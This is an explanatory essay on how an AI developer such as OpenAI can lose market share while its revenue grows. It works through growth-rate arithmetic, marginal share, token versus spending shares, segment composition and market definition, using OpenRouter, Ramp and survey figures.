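# Can a frontier AI developer lose market share while its revenue keeps rising?

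## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are companies that train and sell AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer's market share is its fraction of all sales in a given market. A developer can lose market share while its revenue rises, and does so whenever that revenue grows more slowly than total sales in the market.

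OpenAI looks like a recent case of a developer losing market share while its revenue rises. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Over the same year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. If those two companies were the whole market, OpenAI's share would have fallen from roughly 70% to 37% over that year.

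The 37% is not a reliable estimate of market share. The total leaves out sales by Google, xAI and many Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, so adding their figures combines two different measures. Some companies also run published models on their own machines, and that usage doesn't appear in any seller's accounts. Even whether OpenAI's share rose or fell depends on how the market is defined. In the market for all business software, which doesn't come close to tripling in a year, the same $10 billion would be a gain in share.

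### What developers sell, and through whom

AI developers measure usage in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Programmers connect their software to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The AI developer charges for both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes, at a higher rate for those it writes.

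*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists some prices from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so summarizing a 10,000-token document in 2,000 tokens cost 20 cents. The same job cost 6 cents on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Token prices overstate the gap somewhat, because Kimi K3 writes more tokens for the same work. Running one standard set of tests cost $5,631 with Fable 5 and $2,437 with Kimi K3.

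Subscribers instead pay a flat fee, usually monthly, for a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies also buy finished products, such as coding agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision) like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Taboga argues that most buyers want a finished product rather than a bare model. They are paying for the software that steers the model, the tools and data it can use, the machines that run it, and a contract that makes someone responsible when it fails. These categories overlap, since a company can pay for a coding agent by subscription or by the token. With advertising, the user may pay nothing. OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, but Anthropic has never sold any, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

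The revenue mix varies a lot between developers. Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from usage fees in 2025 and only $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese account of foreign press reports on the listing documents. Usage fees from business customers were still about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. This revenue depends on how much work customers send, so it can rise very fast and could presumably fall fast too. OpenAI started with consumers, and business customers did not provide more than half of its revenue until the third quarter of 2026, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

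Developers' main routes to customers include direct sales, through their own apps, APIs and sales staff, and sales through cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The cloud companies offer the models to their existing customers and collect the money. Amazon's and Google's clouds carried 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar from these sales. Developers disagree about whether to count that share as their own revenue.

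The third route is through other firms' software. A software company buys tokens, builds a product on them and charges its own customers, who may not know which model the product uses. That makes the developer easy to replace. Taboga mentions the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Open-weight models and who gets paid

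Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which hold what the model has learned. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, though the training data and source code may stay private. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model, and many firms can sell access to it. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed-weight, and customers can reach it only through the developer or its partners. One company can release both kinds. OpenAI and Google earn their model revenue mainly from closed-weight models but have also published open-weight ones, the GPT-OSS and Gemma families.

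The developer of a closed-weight model has a claim on every paid use, while payment for using an open-weight model goes first to whoever runs it. Moonshot AI can sell access to an open-weight Kimi model, but so can a hosting company that downloads the weights and rents chips. When a customer buys from the hosting company, the payment goes to that company and the owner of the chips, and Moonshot's share depends on the licence and may be zero. A company that runs the model on its own machines pays for hardware, electricity and staff, but may pay nothing for the model.

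Competition among hosts also holds the price down. Taboga argues that no single vendor could set the price of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, because anyone could serve it for the cost of renting the chips. DeepSeek itself charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its closest equivalent. A developer that publishes good weights may also lack the computing power to serve them. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity.

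For these reasons, open-weight models can take a large part of the usage and a much smaller part of the money. Taboga reports estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. In one week of January 2025, closed-weight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the tokens there. In a week of July 2026, they handled 23%. Over the same period, their weekly volume rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. This is the pattern the question asks about, measured in tokens instead of dollars. The estimates cover a single marketplace where switching models is unusually easy, so the fall in share across all customers may well have been smaller.

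### Share, revenue and run-rate

Revenue is what a seller earns from customers over some period, before subtracting costs. It differs from profit. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $567 million in a quarter when it had $17 billion of revenue. The total market is the combined revenue of all the sellers counted as competitors. A seller's market share is its revenue divided by that total.

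An invented market with three sellers shows how the terms fit together.

| Seller | Revenue, year 1 | Share, year 1 | Revenue, year 2 | Share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $50 million | 50% | $80 million | 40% |
| Birch | $30 million | 30% | $50 million | 25% |
| Cedar | $20 million | 20% | $70 million | 35% |
| Total market | $100 million | 100% | $200 million | 100% |

Alder is still the biggest seller, and its revenue rose by 60%. But the market doubled, so Alder's share fell by ten points. Birch also lost share, although its revenue rose by two thirds. The table doesn't show whether Alder's customers left for Cedar. They may all have stayed and bought more, while Cedar sold to first-time buyers.

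The term that causes the most trouble is run-rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. If Alder sold $9 million in December of year 2, its run-rate was $108 million, although its revenue for the year was only $80 million. Both figures are correct, but mixing them is a mistake. Dividing Alder's run-rate by the market's actual revenue of $200 million gives a share of 54%, which looks like a gain in a year when Alder's share fell.

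Real figures show the same gap. OpenAI's run-rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Yet its revenue from July to September was $10 billion, which is only $40 billion a year. Both figures can be right if September was much stronger than July. This is hard to check because OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run-rate, which can be based on a quarter, a month or a single day. The choice of period matters most around a spike. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's advertising run-rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It isn't yet clear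 how much of that increase will last until February.

### Who needs the answer

Investors have the most obvious use for an answer. A developer whose revenue rises because it keeps winning customers is a different investment from one whose revenue rises because the whole market is growing. The two can report identical growth for years, but their growth rates diverge when the market slows. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early December it had lowered its target and was still struggling to fill the round, and Forlini suggests that slower revenue growth may be one reason. Investors also want to know how much revenue depends on a few large buyers and how much of it customers have committed to by contract, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Dependence on large buyers is a current concern for Anthropic because two customers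 each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to 龙.

Competition authorities care about market share because a seller with a large, secure share can raise prices or shut out rivals. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share. In the invented market above, the index fell from 3,800 in year 1 to 3,450 in year 2, so the market became less concentrated even though every seller grew. An authority that looked only at Alder's record revenue would draw the wrong conclusion about its power.

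Customers have a narrower worry about being stuck with one provider. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million over twelve months. Franzen advises companies to consider guaranteed capacity and the ability to move work between providers alongside model quality. A developer's falling share is mildly good news for these customers because it suggests that workable alternatives exist. But it is weak evidence that any particular customer can switch, since that customer's systems may depend on one model even when many others are available.

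Governments also ask about dependence, but often on a country rather than a company. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Taboga places these measures in a wider debate about privacy, security and strategic dependence. For measuring dependence on a country, the useful figure is the combined share of all its developers, which can rise even while one of them loses share.

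Anyone making or checking a claim about a developer's market share can start by comparing growth rates. They can then identify which market and unit of measurement the claim uses, make the revenue figures comparable, and allow for usage that nobody counts. After that, they can ask whether rivals took the developer's customers or found new ones, and how long the developer's revenue can keep rising.

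## The arithmetic test

Since market share is a developer's revenue divided by the market's, its change between two periods of equal length depends only on two growth rates:

new share ÷ old share = (1 + developer's growth rate) ÷ (1 + market's growth rate)

A developer's market share falls while its revenue rises exactly when its revenue is growing, but more slowly than the market. For example, a developer that grows 80% in a year loses share if the market doubles in that time, whereas growth of 3% is enough to gain share if the market grows only 2%.

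It's tempting to treat revenue growth as the sum of two parts, a change in share and the growth of the market. Tanusondjaja, Graham and colleagues, in *A rising tide lifts all boats*, did this for 189 makers of packaged goods in Britain and the United States. But the two parts compound, so the exact relation is a product:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + change in share) × (1 + market growth)

Here the change in share is a percentage of the old share, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts as −50%. Adding this change to market growth to estimate revenue growth caused little error in the packaged-goods data, where no product category grew much more than 10% in a year. If a category grows 3% and a firm's share rises 5%, the sum is 8% and the true figure is 8.15%. The error is much larger in fast-growing markets. If a hypothetical market quadruples while a developer's share halves, adding gives revenue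 growth of 250% (300% minus 50%), but the developer's revenue has only doubled, which is growth of 100%.

Revenue is market share times market size, so the log changes in share and market size add up to the log change in revenue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this sum to track individual model versions on OpenRouter. Over most of its first year, the median leading version lost 2.45 log points of revenue share while the market gained 2.53 (about a twelvefold increase), so the version's revenue stayed roughly flat. A developer can do much better than any one of its versions because it keeps releasing new ones.

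Tanusondjaja and colleagues also found that category growth matters more to big sellers. It accounted for an average of 27% of the yearly rise or fall in revenue at firms with less than a tenth of their category, and 60% at firms with 40% or more. I would not apply those percentages to AI, which is a very different market from detergent, but the pattern makes sense because a seller that already has half the market has less room to grow by taking sales from others.

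### The break-even rule

Since revenue is share times market, a developer that loses share keeps its revenue only if the market multiplies by at least:

old share ÷ new share

If a developer's share falls from 50% to 25%, the market must double for its revenue to stay the same. Revenue rises if the market grows by more than that and falls if it grows by less, even if that growth is fast. For example, if a hypothetical market grows from $10 billion to $15 billion while a developer's share drops from 50% to 30%, the developer's revenue falls by 10%, from $5 billion to $4.5 billion. The market grew to 1.5 times its original size, but it had to reach 1.67 times for the developer to break even.

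The market growth needed to offset a loss of share depends on the proportion of its share a developer loses, not the number of percentage points. A developer that drops from 60% to 50% needs the market to grow 20% to keep its revenue level, while one that drops from 20% to 10%, also ten points, needs the market to double. Spread over three years, that doubling requires growth of only 26% a year.

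Tanusondjaja and colleagues cite the extreme case of Nokia, whose market share fell from 49% in 2007 to 3% within six years as smartphones took over. The market would have had to grow about sixteenfold to keep Nokia's revenue from falling.

Readers can use the same rule to catch a bad claim. Suppose an analyst writes that a developer's share fell from 40% to 20% while its revenue tripled. The market must then have grown sixfold, because market size is revenue divided by share, and 3 divided by 0.5 is 6. If the analyst also says that the market tripled, at least one of the three figures must be wrong or refer to a different market or period. This check needs no outside data and is worth doing before arguing about causes.

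### Marginal share

A developer's marginal share is the fraction of the market's revenue growth that it captured, calculated by dividing the change in its revenue by the change in the market's revenue.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $10 billion | $40 billion | +$30 billion |
| Developer's revenue | $6 billion | $12 billion | +$6 billion |
| Developer's share | 60% | 30% | −30 points |

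The developer's revenue doubled, but it captured only $6 billion of the $30 billion in new spending, a marginal share of 20%. Its year 2 share is a weighted average of its old share and its marginal share. A quarter of year 2 spending was already there in year 1 and three quarters is new, so the developer's year 2 share is (0.25 × 60%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 30%.

An economics textbook from Macmillan explains the same principle with school grades. A grade below a student's average pulls the average down, even if the grade is a respectable one. In a growing market, there are three main cases:

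| Marginal share | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above the current share | Rises | Rises |
| Between zero and the current share | Rises | Falls |
| Below zero | Falls | Falls |

Unlike a comparison of growth rates, this version of the test also gives the level that share is heading toward. If the developer in the example keeps capturing 20% of new spending, its share will keep falling toward 20% but never go below it. If the market quadruples again, to $160 billion, the developer will have $36 billion in revenue and a 22.5% share. A developer's share can therefore fall for a long time while its revenue rises every year, as long as the market keeps growing.

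Marginal share also responds to a change sooner than overall share, because it excludes existing sales. Taboga's OpenRouter estimates imply that closed-weight models from the four big American developers accounted for about 61% of the growth in tokens in the year to January 2026, and 17% in the next six months.

Marginal share can mislead when the market has barely changed. If a hypothetical market grows from $40 billion to $40.5 billion and a developer's revenue grows by $0.5 billion, its marginal share is 100%, which is little help in predicting the next year. Marginal share also reflects only the net change in revenue. A developer whose revenue rose by $6 billion may have lost $3 billion from old customers and gained $9 billion from new ones. In a shrinking market, the change in market size is negative, which reverses the sign of marginal share, so the three cases above no longer apply.

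### Price and quantity

Revenue is price times quantity, and either can drive a change in share. A developer's value share is its part of the money spent, while its volume share is its part of a physical count, such as tokens. The link between them is relative price, meaning the developer's average price divided by the market's average price:

value share = volume share × relative price

The Marketing Dictionary's *market share* entry gives the same relation in reverse, dividing revenue share by unit share to get relative price. According to the entry, the two kinds of share can show widely different trends. They can even move in opposite directions, as in this invented market. Everyone charges $2 per million tokens in year 1, and the last two columns show alternative versions of year 2.

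| | Year 1 | Year 2, if rivals get cheaper | Year 2, if the developer gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tokens | 50 trillion | 100 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Developer's price per million | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| Rivals' tokens | 50 trillion | 300 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Rivals' price per million | $2.00 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
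| Rivals' revenue | $100 million | $120 million | $200 million |
| Developer's volume share | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Developer's value share | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

If rivals get cheaper, the developer's share of tokens halves, but its share of total spending rises. If the developer itself gets cheaper, it handles most of the tokens, but its share of spending falls. Its revenue rises in both cases, so in each case it would be accurate to report either that the developer lost share while its revenue rose or that it gained share, depending on whether share is measured in tokens or spending.

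The two shares diverge easily in AI because open-weight models have low prices and high usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, also reports this pattern.

Price cuts add a second break-even condition. A developer that cuts its price by 60% needs to sell 2.5 times as many tokens to keep the same revenue. The developer in the last column sold three times as many, so its revenue rose by 20%. It is uncertain whether real customers respond that strongly. *State of AI* reports that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, which would mean about 9% less revenue. But that figure comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways, and a cheap model may get little use because it isn't very good. Zhang and colleagues, who adjust for capability, found that a 10% lower price went with roughly 7% more usage, which would still reduce revenue slightly. They caution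 that expensive models may have advantages they couldn't measure, in which case the true response to price is stronger.

An average price can also fall without any price cuts. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by 17% a year, although developers rarely changed the list price of a model already on sale. Customers were moving to cheaper models. A single developer's average price can also fall if its customers switch from its largest model to its smallest, and its revenue then grows more slowly than its token count.

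### A changing mix of segments

Most markets contain segments that grow at different speeds, so a developer can lose overall share without losing share in any segment.

A hypothetical developer has 60% of a coding segment and 10% of a bulk-processing segment, where customers run large numbers of simple jobs such as sorting documents. Each segment starts at $10 billion. Coding then grows to $20 billion and bulk processing to $100 billion, while the developer's share of each stays the same. Its revenue rises from $7 billion to $22 billion, but its share of the total market falls from 35% to about 18%. This is a composition effect: bulk processing, where the developer has only 10%, has grown from half the market to five sixths of it. Even if the developer had increased its share to 65% of coding and 12% of bulk processing, its overall share would still have fallen to about 21%.

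Trade economists have the same problem with countries' exports. A country can lose share of world trade because its goods became less competitive, or because it happened to specialise in goods for which demand grew slowly. Bonanno (2014), in *A note*, sets out a standard way to separate these. Applied to one set of segments, the method splits a change in overall share into three parts:

- the change in share within each segment, weighted by the segments' original sizes (the competitiveness effect);
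- the change in the segments' relative sizes, weighted by the seller's original shares (the composition effect);
- an interaction between the two, which is positive if the seller gained share in the segments that became more important and lost it in those that became less important.

The interaction can be large when segments grow at very different speeds. Suppose the developer's share of coding had instead slipped from 60% to 50%, while its share of bulk processing edged up from 10% to 12%. The totals come out exactly the same:

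| | Segment shares unchanged | Coding share falls, bulk share rises |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from coding | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue from bulk processing | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Total revenue | $22 billion | $22 billion |
| Overall share | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Competitiveness effect | 0 points | −4.0 points |
| Composition effect | −16.7 points | −16.7 points |
| Interaction | 0 points | +4.0 points |

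An investor would presumably want to know which of these had happened, since in the second case the developer is losing share in its strongest segment. Overall share and total revenue don't distinguish the two cases. Even the split depends on the choice of weights. If the second case is weighted by the segments' final sizes, the competitiveness effect is zero, because a two-point gain in a $100 billion segment offsets a ten-point loss in a $20 billion one.

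Bonanno stresses that the method is descriptive. It rests on an identity, which is true by definition, so it can't establish causes or predict the next change. The results also vary with how finely the analyst divides the market. "Coding", for example, might contain a slow-growing segment where the developer is strong and a fast-growing one where it is weak. Sellers also help create demand, so it is wrong to treat the composition effect as simple bad luck. If bulk processing grew tenfold because of a rival's low prices, the rival's success appears in the calculation as a change in segment sizes.

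Some business analysts exclude composition from "market share". McKinsey Quarterly's *The granularity of growth* measures a company's share performance segment by segment and counts the growth of the segments separately. By that definition, the developer that held 60% and 10% lost no share. Among more than 200 large companies, revenue grew by an average of 8.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. Of that, 5.5 percentage points came from growth in the companies' segments, 3.0 from buying and selling businesses, and only 0.1 from gains in share.

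Gains and losses cancel out in those averages. Differences in share performance explained 22% of the differences in growth between companies, and 37% in high technology, where short product lives make shifts in share more common. So a composition effect is a good explanation to check first when an AI developer's overall share falls, but it may not explain the whole decline.

### Where the lost share went

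Market shares add up to 100%, so when one seller loses share, others must gain it, but revenue can rise for every seller at once. If every developer named in a chart has lost share, a seller or category of sellers missing from the chart must have gained it.

A market's growth rate is the average of its sellers' growth rates, weighted by their original shares. In the invented market of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Alder started with a 50% share and grew by 60%, which contributed 30 percentage points to the market's growth. Birch contributed 20 points and Cedar 50, for total market growth of 100%. Someone who saw only the market total and the figures for Alder and Birch could have worked out that a third seller had grown much faster than either.

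Leaving sellers out of the total can also reverse the result. Suppose the shares of three named developers in another invented market fall from 50%, 30% and 15% to 40%, 25% and 10% over a year, while everyone else's combined share rises from 5% to 25%. If a chart treats the three developers' combined sales as the whole market, the leader's share rises from 52.6% to 53.3%, even though it lost ten percentage points of the full market. Zhang and colleagues avoid a similar error when they calculate shares of tokens, because their total includes traffic from models they couldn't identify.

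## Choosing the market and the unit of share

Between December 2025 and May 2026, four sources gave OpenAI four different market shares. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, put ChatGPT at 46.4% of AI assistant users in May. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put it at 53.7% of visits to assistants in April. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put OpenAI at about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Seven weeks earlier, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a survey by another venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures, had put OpenAI at 27%.

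All four figures could be accurate, because each counts something different in a different market. Calculating a market share requires choosing a unit, such as users or dollars, and deciding whose sales to include.

### What each unit can answer

| Unit | Question it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people does a product reach? | How much each person uses it or pays |
| Visits | How often do people open a website? | Use through phone apps and APIs |
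| Tokens | How much text do the models process? | Price, and differences between kinds of token |
| Paying customers | How widely have companies adopted a product? | The size of each customer's bill |
| Money spent | Who gets the revenue? | Free use, and models that companies run themselves |

Counts of users and customers are easy to misread because they overlap. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, among American companies using Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment service, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The two developers' adoption rates add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the 56.8% total, so at least 28.6% of the companies, or half of those that paid for AI, paid both. Anthropic can therefore gain a customer without OpenAI losing one.

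Customer counts also give small and large customers equal weight. Kharazian found that the median company on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of companies was about $10,200. That top 1% accounted for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could gain thousands of ordinary companies and still lose share of spending if a few heavy users left.

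### Which products belong in the market

Competition authorities draw a market by asking what customers would switch to. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission describe the usual method, the hypothetical monopolist test, in their 2023 *Merger Guidelines*. Applied to AI, it would go roughly like this:

1. Start with a narrow group of products, such as closed-weight models sold for coding.
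2. Imagine that one company controls all of them and raises the price slightly, typically by 5%.
3. Estimate how many sales it would lose to products outside the group.
4. If the price rise would still pay, the group is a market. If it wouldn't, add the closest substitute and ask again.

The loss of sales that would exactly cancel the gain from the higher price depends on the seller's profit margin:

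break-even loss of sales = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin)

Suppose serving a model costs half its price, which leaves a 50% margin. The seller then breaks even on a 5% price rise if it loses 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%, of its sales. If more than 9% of sales would move to open-weight models, the market has to include those models. With an 80% margin, the threshold drops to about 6%, because each lost sale costs the seller more profit.

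The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight and closed-weight models share a market. Some closed-weight models sell well at nearly thirty times the price of a popular open-weight one, which suggests that many buyers don't see them as close substitutes. But the test is how customers respond to a change in price, and products with very different prices can still limit what each other's sellers can charge. In *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, Kharazian (2026) compares open-weight models to low-cost airlines. He argues that these models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, even though they account for only 1% of AI spending on Ramp. If he is right, they belong in the market despite their small share of its revenue.

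The test can mislead if prices are already high. In 1956 the US Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with other flexible wrapping materials. Du Pont made almost three quarters of the cellophane sold in the country, but cellophane was less than a fifth of flexible wrapping, so du Pont won. Economists later objected that du Pont may already have raised its price so far that customers were ready to switch to inferior materials. An AI developer with an expensive model could appear to lack market power for the same reason.

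Free chat assistants need a different version of the test, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. An authority can instead ask whether users would leave if the product got worse, for example through more advertising or tighter limits on use.

Most published AI shares don't come from any such test. Their authors pick a category that suits the available data, usually one of these:

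- chat assistants, whether or not the user pays;
- companies' purchases of AI products;
- access to models billed by the token;
- all spending on AI.

The categories differ greatly in size. Tully and colleagues estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications and $12.5 billion on access to models through APIs. If OpenAI's 27% applies to that $12.5 billion, it equals about $3.4 billion, or 9% of the $37 billion. OpenAI's share of the larger market was higher than 9%, because Menlo counts ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's subscription for companies, as an application. Even the $37 billion leaves out chips, the hosting of models by cloud companies, and AI features inside existing software.

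### Consumer assistants

Sensor Tower and Similarweb both estimate use without the developers' own records. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% in May 2026 and estimated that it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. If both figures rest on the same count, all the assistants together had about 2.4 billion users. That total would count twice anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so ChatGPT's share could fall just because its users tried a second assistant.

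Similarweb put ChatGPT's share of visits at 77.6% in May 2025 and 53.7% in April 2026. By the break-even rule, total visits had to grow by about 45% over that period for ChatGPT's visits to hold steady. But visits are a poor measure of revenue. A subscriber who moves from the website to the phone app no longer adds to web visits but still pays the same fee, and a free user may bring in a little advertising revenue or none.

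The two series also can't be joined end to end, because one measures visits and the other measures users. ChatGPT did not lose seven points between April and May 2026; it had 53.7% of visits in April and 46.4% of users in May. Both series also depend on what counts as an assistant. Someone who reads an AI answer at the top of a Google search page has used a Google model, but probably wouldn't be counted as a visitor to Gemini.

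### What companies buy

Menlo's figures come from a survey of about 500 decision-makers at American companies, who estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each company or application and compared the results with published financial figures. The shares are therefore estimates of spending based on usage. By these estimates, OpenAI's share of companies' model spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%.

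OpenAI's sales to these buyers almost certainly rose even as its share fell from 50% to 27%. For its sales to stay level, the market had to grow to 1.85 times its earlier size. Menlo's estimate of all company spending on generative AI rose from $1.7 billion to $37 billion over the same two years, a nearly 22-fold increase. The infrastructure part, which includes access to models, doubled in 2025 alone.

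This happened even though buyers rarely switch providers. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of respondents had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Existing customers can keep their current provider and still send most of their new work to others.

The a16z survey by Wang and colleagues covers much larger buyers: 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI's share of spending was falling as Anthropic and Google gained, but spending on all three grew strongly. The average company's spending on models had risen from about $4.5 million to $7 million over two years. If that average represents the whole group, OpenAI's sales would have fallen only if it had started with more than 87% of spending.

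Much of the gap between 27% and 56% probably comes from who answered. Wang and colleagues excluded AI coding startups, which buy large amounts of model access, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Tully and colleagues included startups and gave bigger applications more weight. Neither survey is representative of all companies. The executives in a16z's survey were not randomly selected, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may over-represent companies further ahead with AI.

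Both firms also have money at stake. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey put its own company first. That doesn't make either result false, since both choices of market are defensible, but it is a good reason to look for a third source. (a16z has also backed xAI and Mistral, and both firms have backed OpenRouter.)

A third source, Ramp, records companies' payments instead of asking people about them. Its data cover more than 70,000 American companies, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the figures. Сизов notes that Ramp's customers lean towards technology and that the data miss large enterprises that manage spending through other providers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in this group in May 2026, when 41% of companies paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI. By contrast, Wang and colleagues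 cite a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic.

Reports that repeat a panel's results can omit its limits. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp. If so, it describes Ramp's customers, not all American businesses.

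Ramp's monthly figures also show a developer gaining share by one unit while losing it by another. In October 2026, the proportion of companies paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points, while OpenAI's held steady. But spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1%, and spending on Anthropic's by 0.5%. Total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If that total is comparable with the developers' figures, Anthropic gained customers and revenue but lost a little of its share of spending.

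The order reversed in November, when Kharazian reports that spending fell 6.2% at OpenAI and rose 5.5% at Anthropic, while the total rose 0.6%. OpenAI's share of spending on Ramp so fell about 7% from its October level, and this time its sales fell too. The Thanksgiving holiday reduced spending that month, so one bad November is weak evidence of a trend.

### Tokens and dollars on OpenRouter

The gap between volume share and value share is widest on OpenRouter, which handles only part of the market. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. During that year, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from under a third to more than three quarters. The token counts for each group below are calculated from OpenRouter's totals and shares.

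| | Week of December 1, 2025 | Week of November 23, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 5.4 trillion | 250 trillion | 46 times |
| Open-weight share | 31% | 78% | |
| Open-weight tokens | 1.7 trillion | 195 trillion | 116 times |
| Closed-weight share | 69% | 22% | |
| Closed-weight tokens | 3.7 trillion | 55 trillion | 15 times |

Closed-weight models' share of token volume fell by more than two thirds, even though they processed nearly fifteen times as many tokens. They accounted for 21% of the growth in total volume.

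Closed-weight models, however, still received nearly three quarters of spending at the end of the year. From early January to late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold but spending grew only 8.4-fold, because the average price per million tokens fell by 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14.

Tokens are also moving to open-weight models outside OpenRouter. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that these models handled 56% of the tokens on a similar service run by the software company Vercel in August 2026. Open-weight models take about 26% of spending on OpenRouter but 1% on Ramp, although Kharazian's Ramp figure leaves out models that companies run themselves. Their share of "the market" can thus be 78%, about 26% or 1%, depending on the unit and the customers.

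### The implied price gap

OpenRouter's shares of tokens and spending are enough to estimate how much more a closed-weight token costs:

price gap = (closed-weight spending ÷ open-weight spending) × (open-weight tokens ÷ closed-weight tokens)

If "nearly three quarters" means 74%, the average closed-weight token costs about 10 times as much as the average open-weight token, since (74 ÷ 26) × (78 ÷ 22) is about 10. If the overall average price was $0.14 per million tokens, closed-weight tokens cost about $0.47 per million and open-weight tokens about $0.05.

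This calculation assumes that the shares of tokens and spending come from the same week and cover the same traffic, which is only roughly true. The figures for paid use exclude free models and traffic that customers pay for through their own accounts with a developer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If the 78% includes free open-weight tokens, the price gap between paid tokens is less than tenfold. It would be about ninefold if free open-weight use made up a tenth of all tokens. Excluding customers' own accounts could make the estimate too low if those customers mostly use closed-weight models. Using the 73% open-weight share from two weeks earlier gives a gap of about eightfold.

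The gap in list prices is smaller. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that the median closed-weight model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open-weight one (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 9.05). That analysis counts every model equally, regardless of use. The tenfold estimate is larger because it reflects what customers buy, and much of the open-weight traffic goes to very cheap models.

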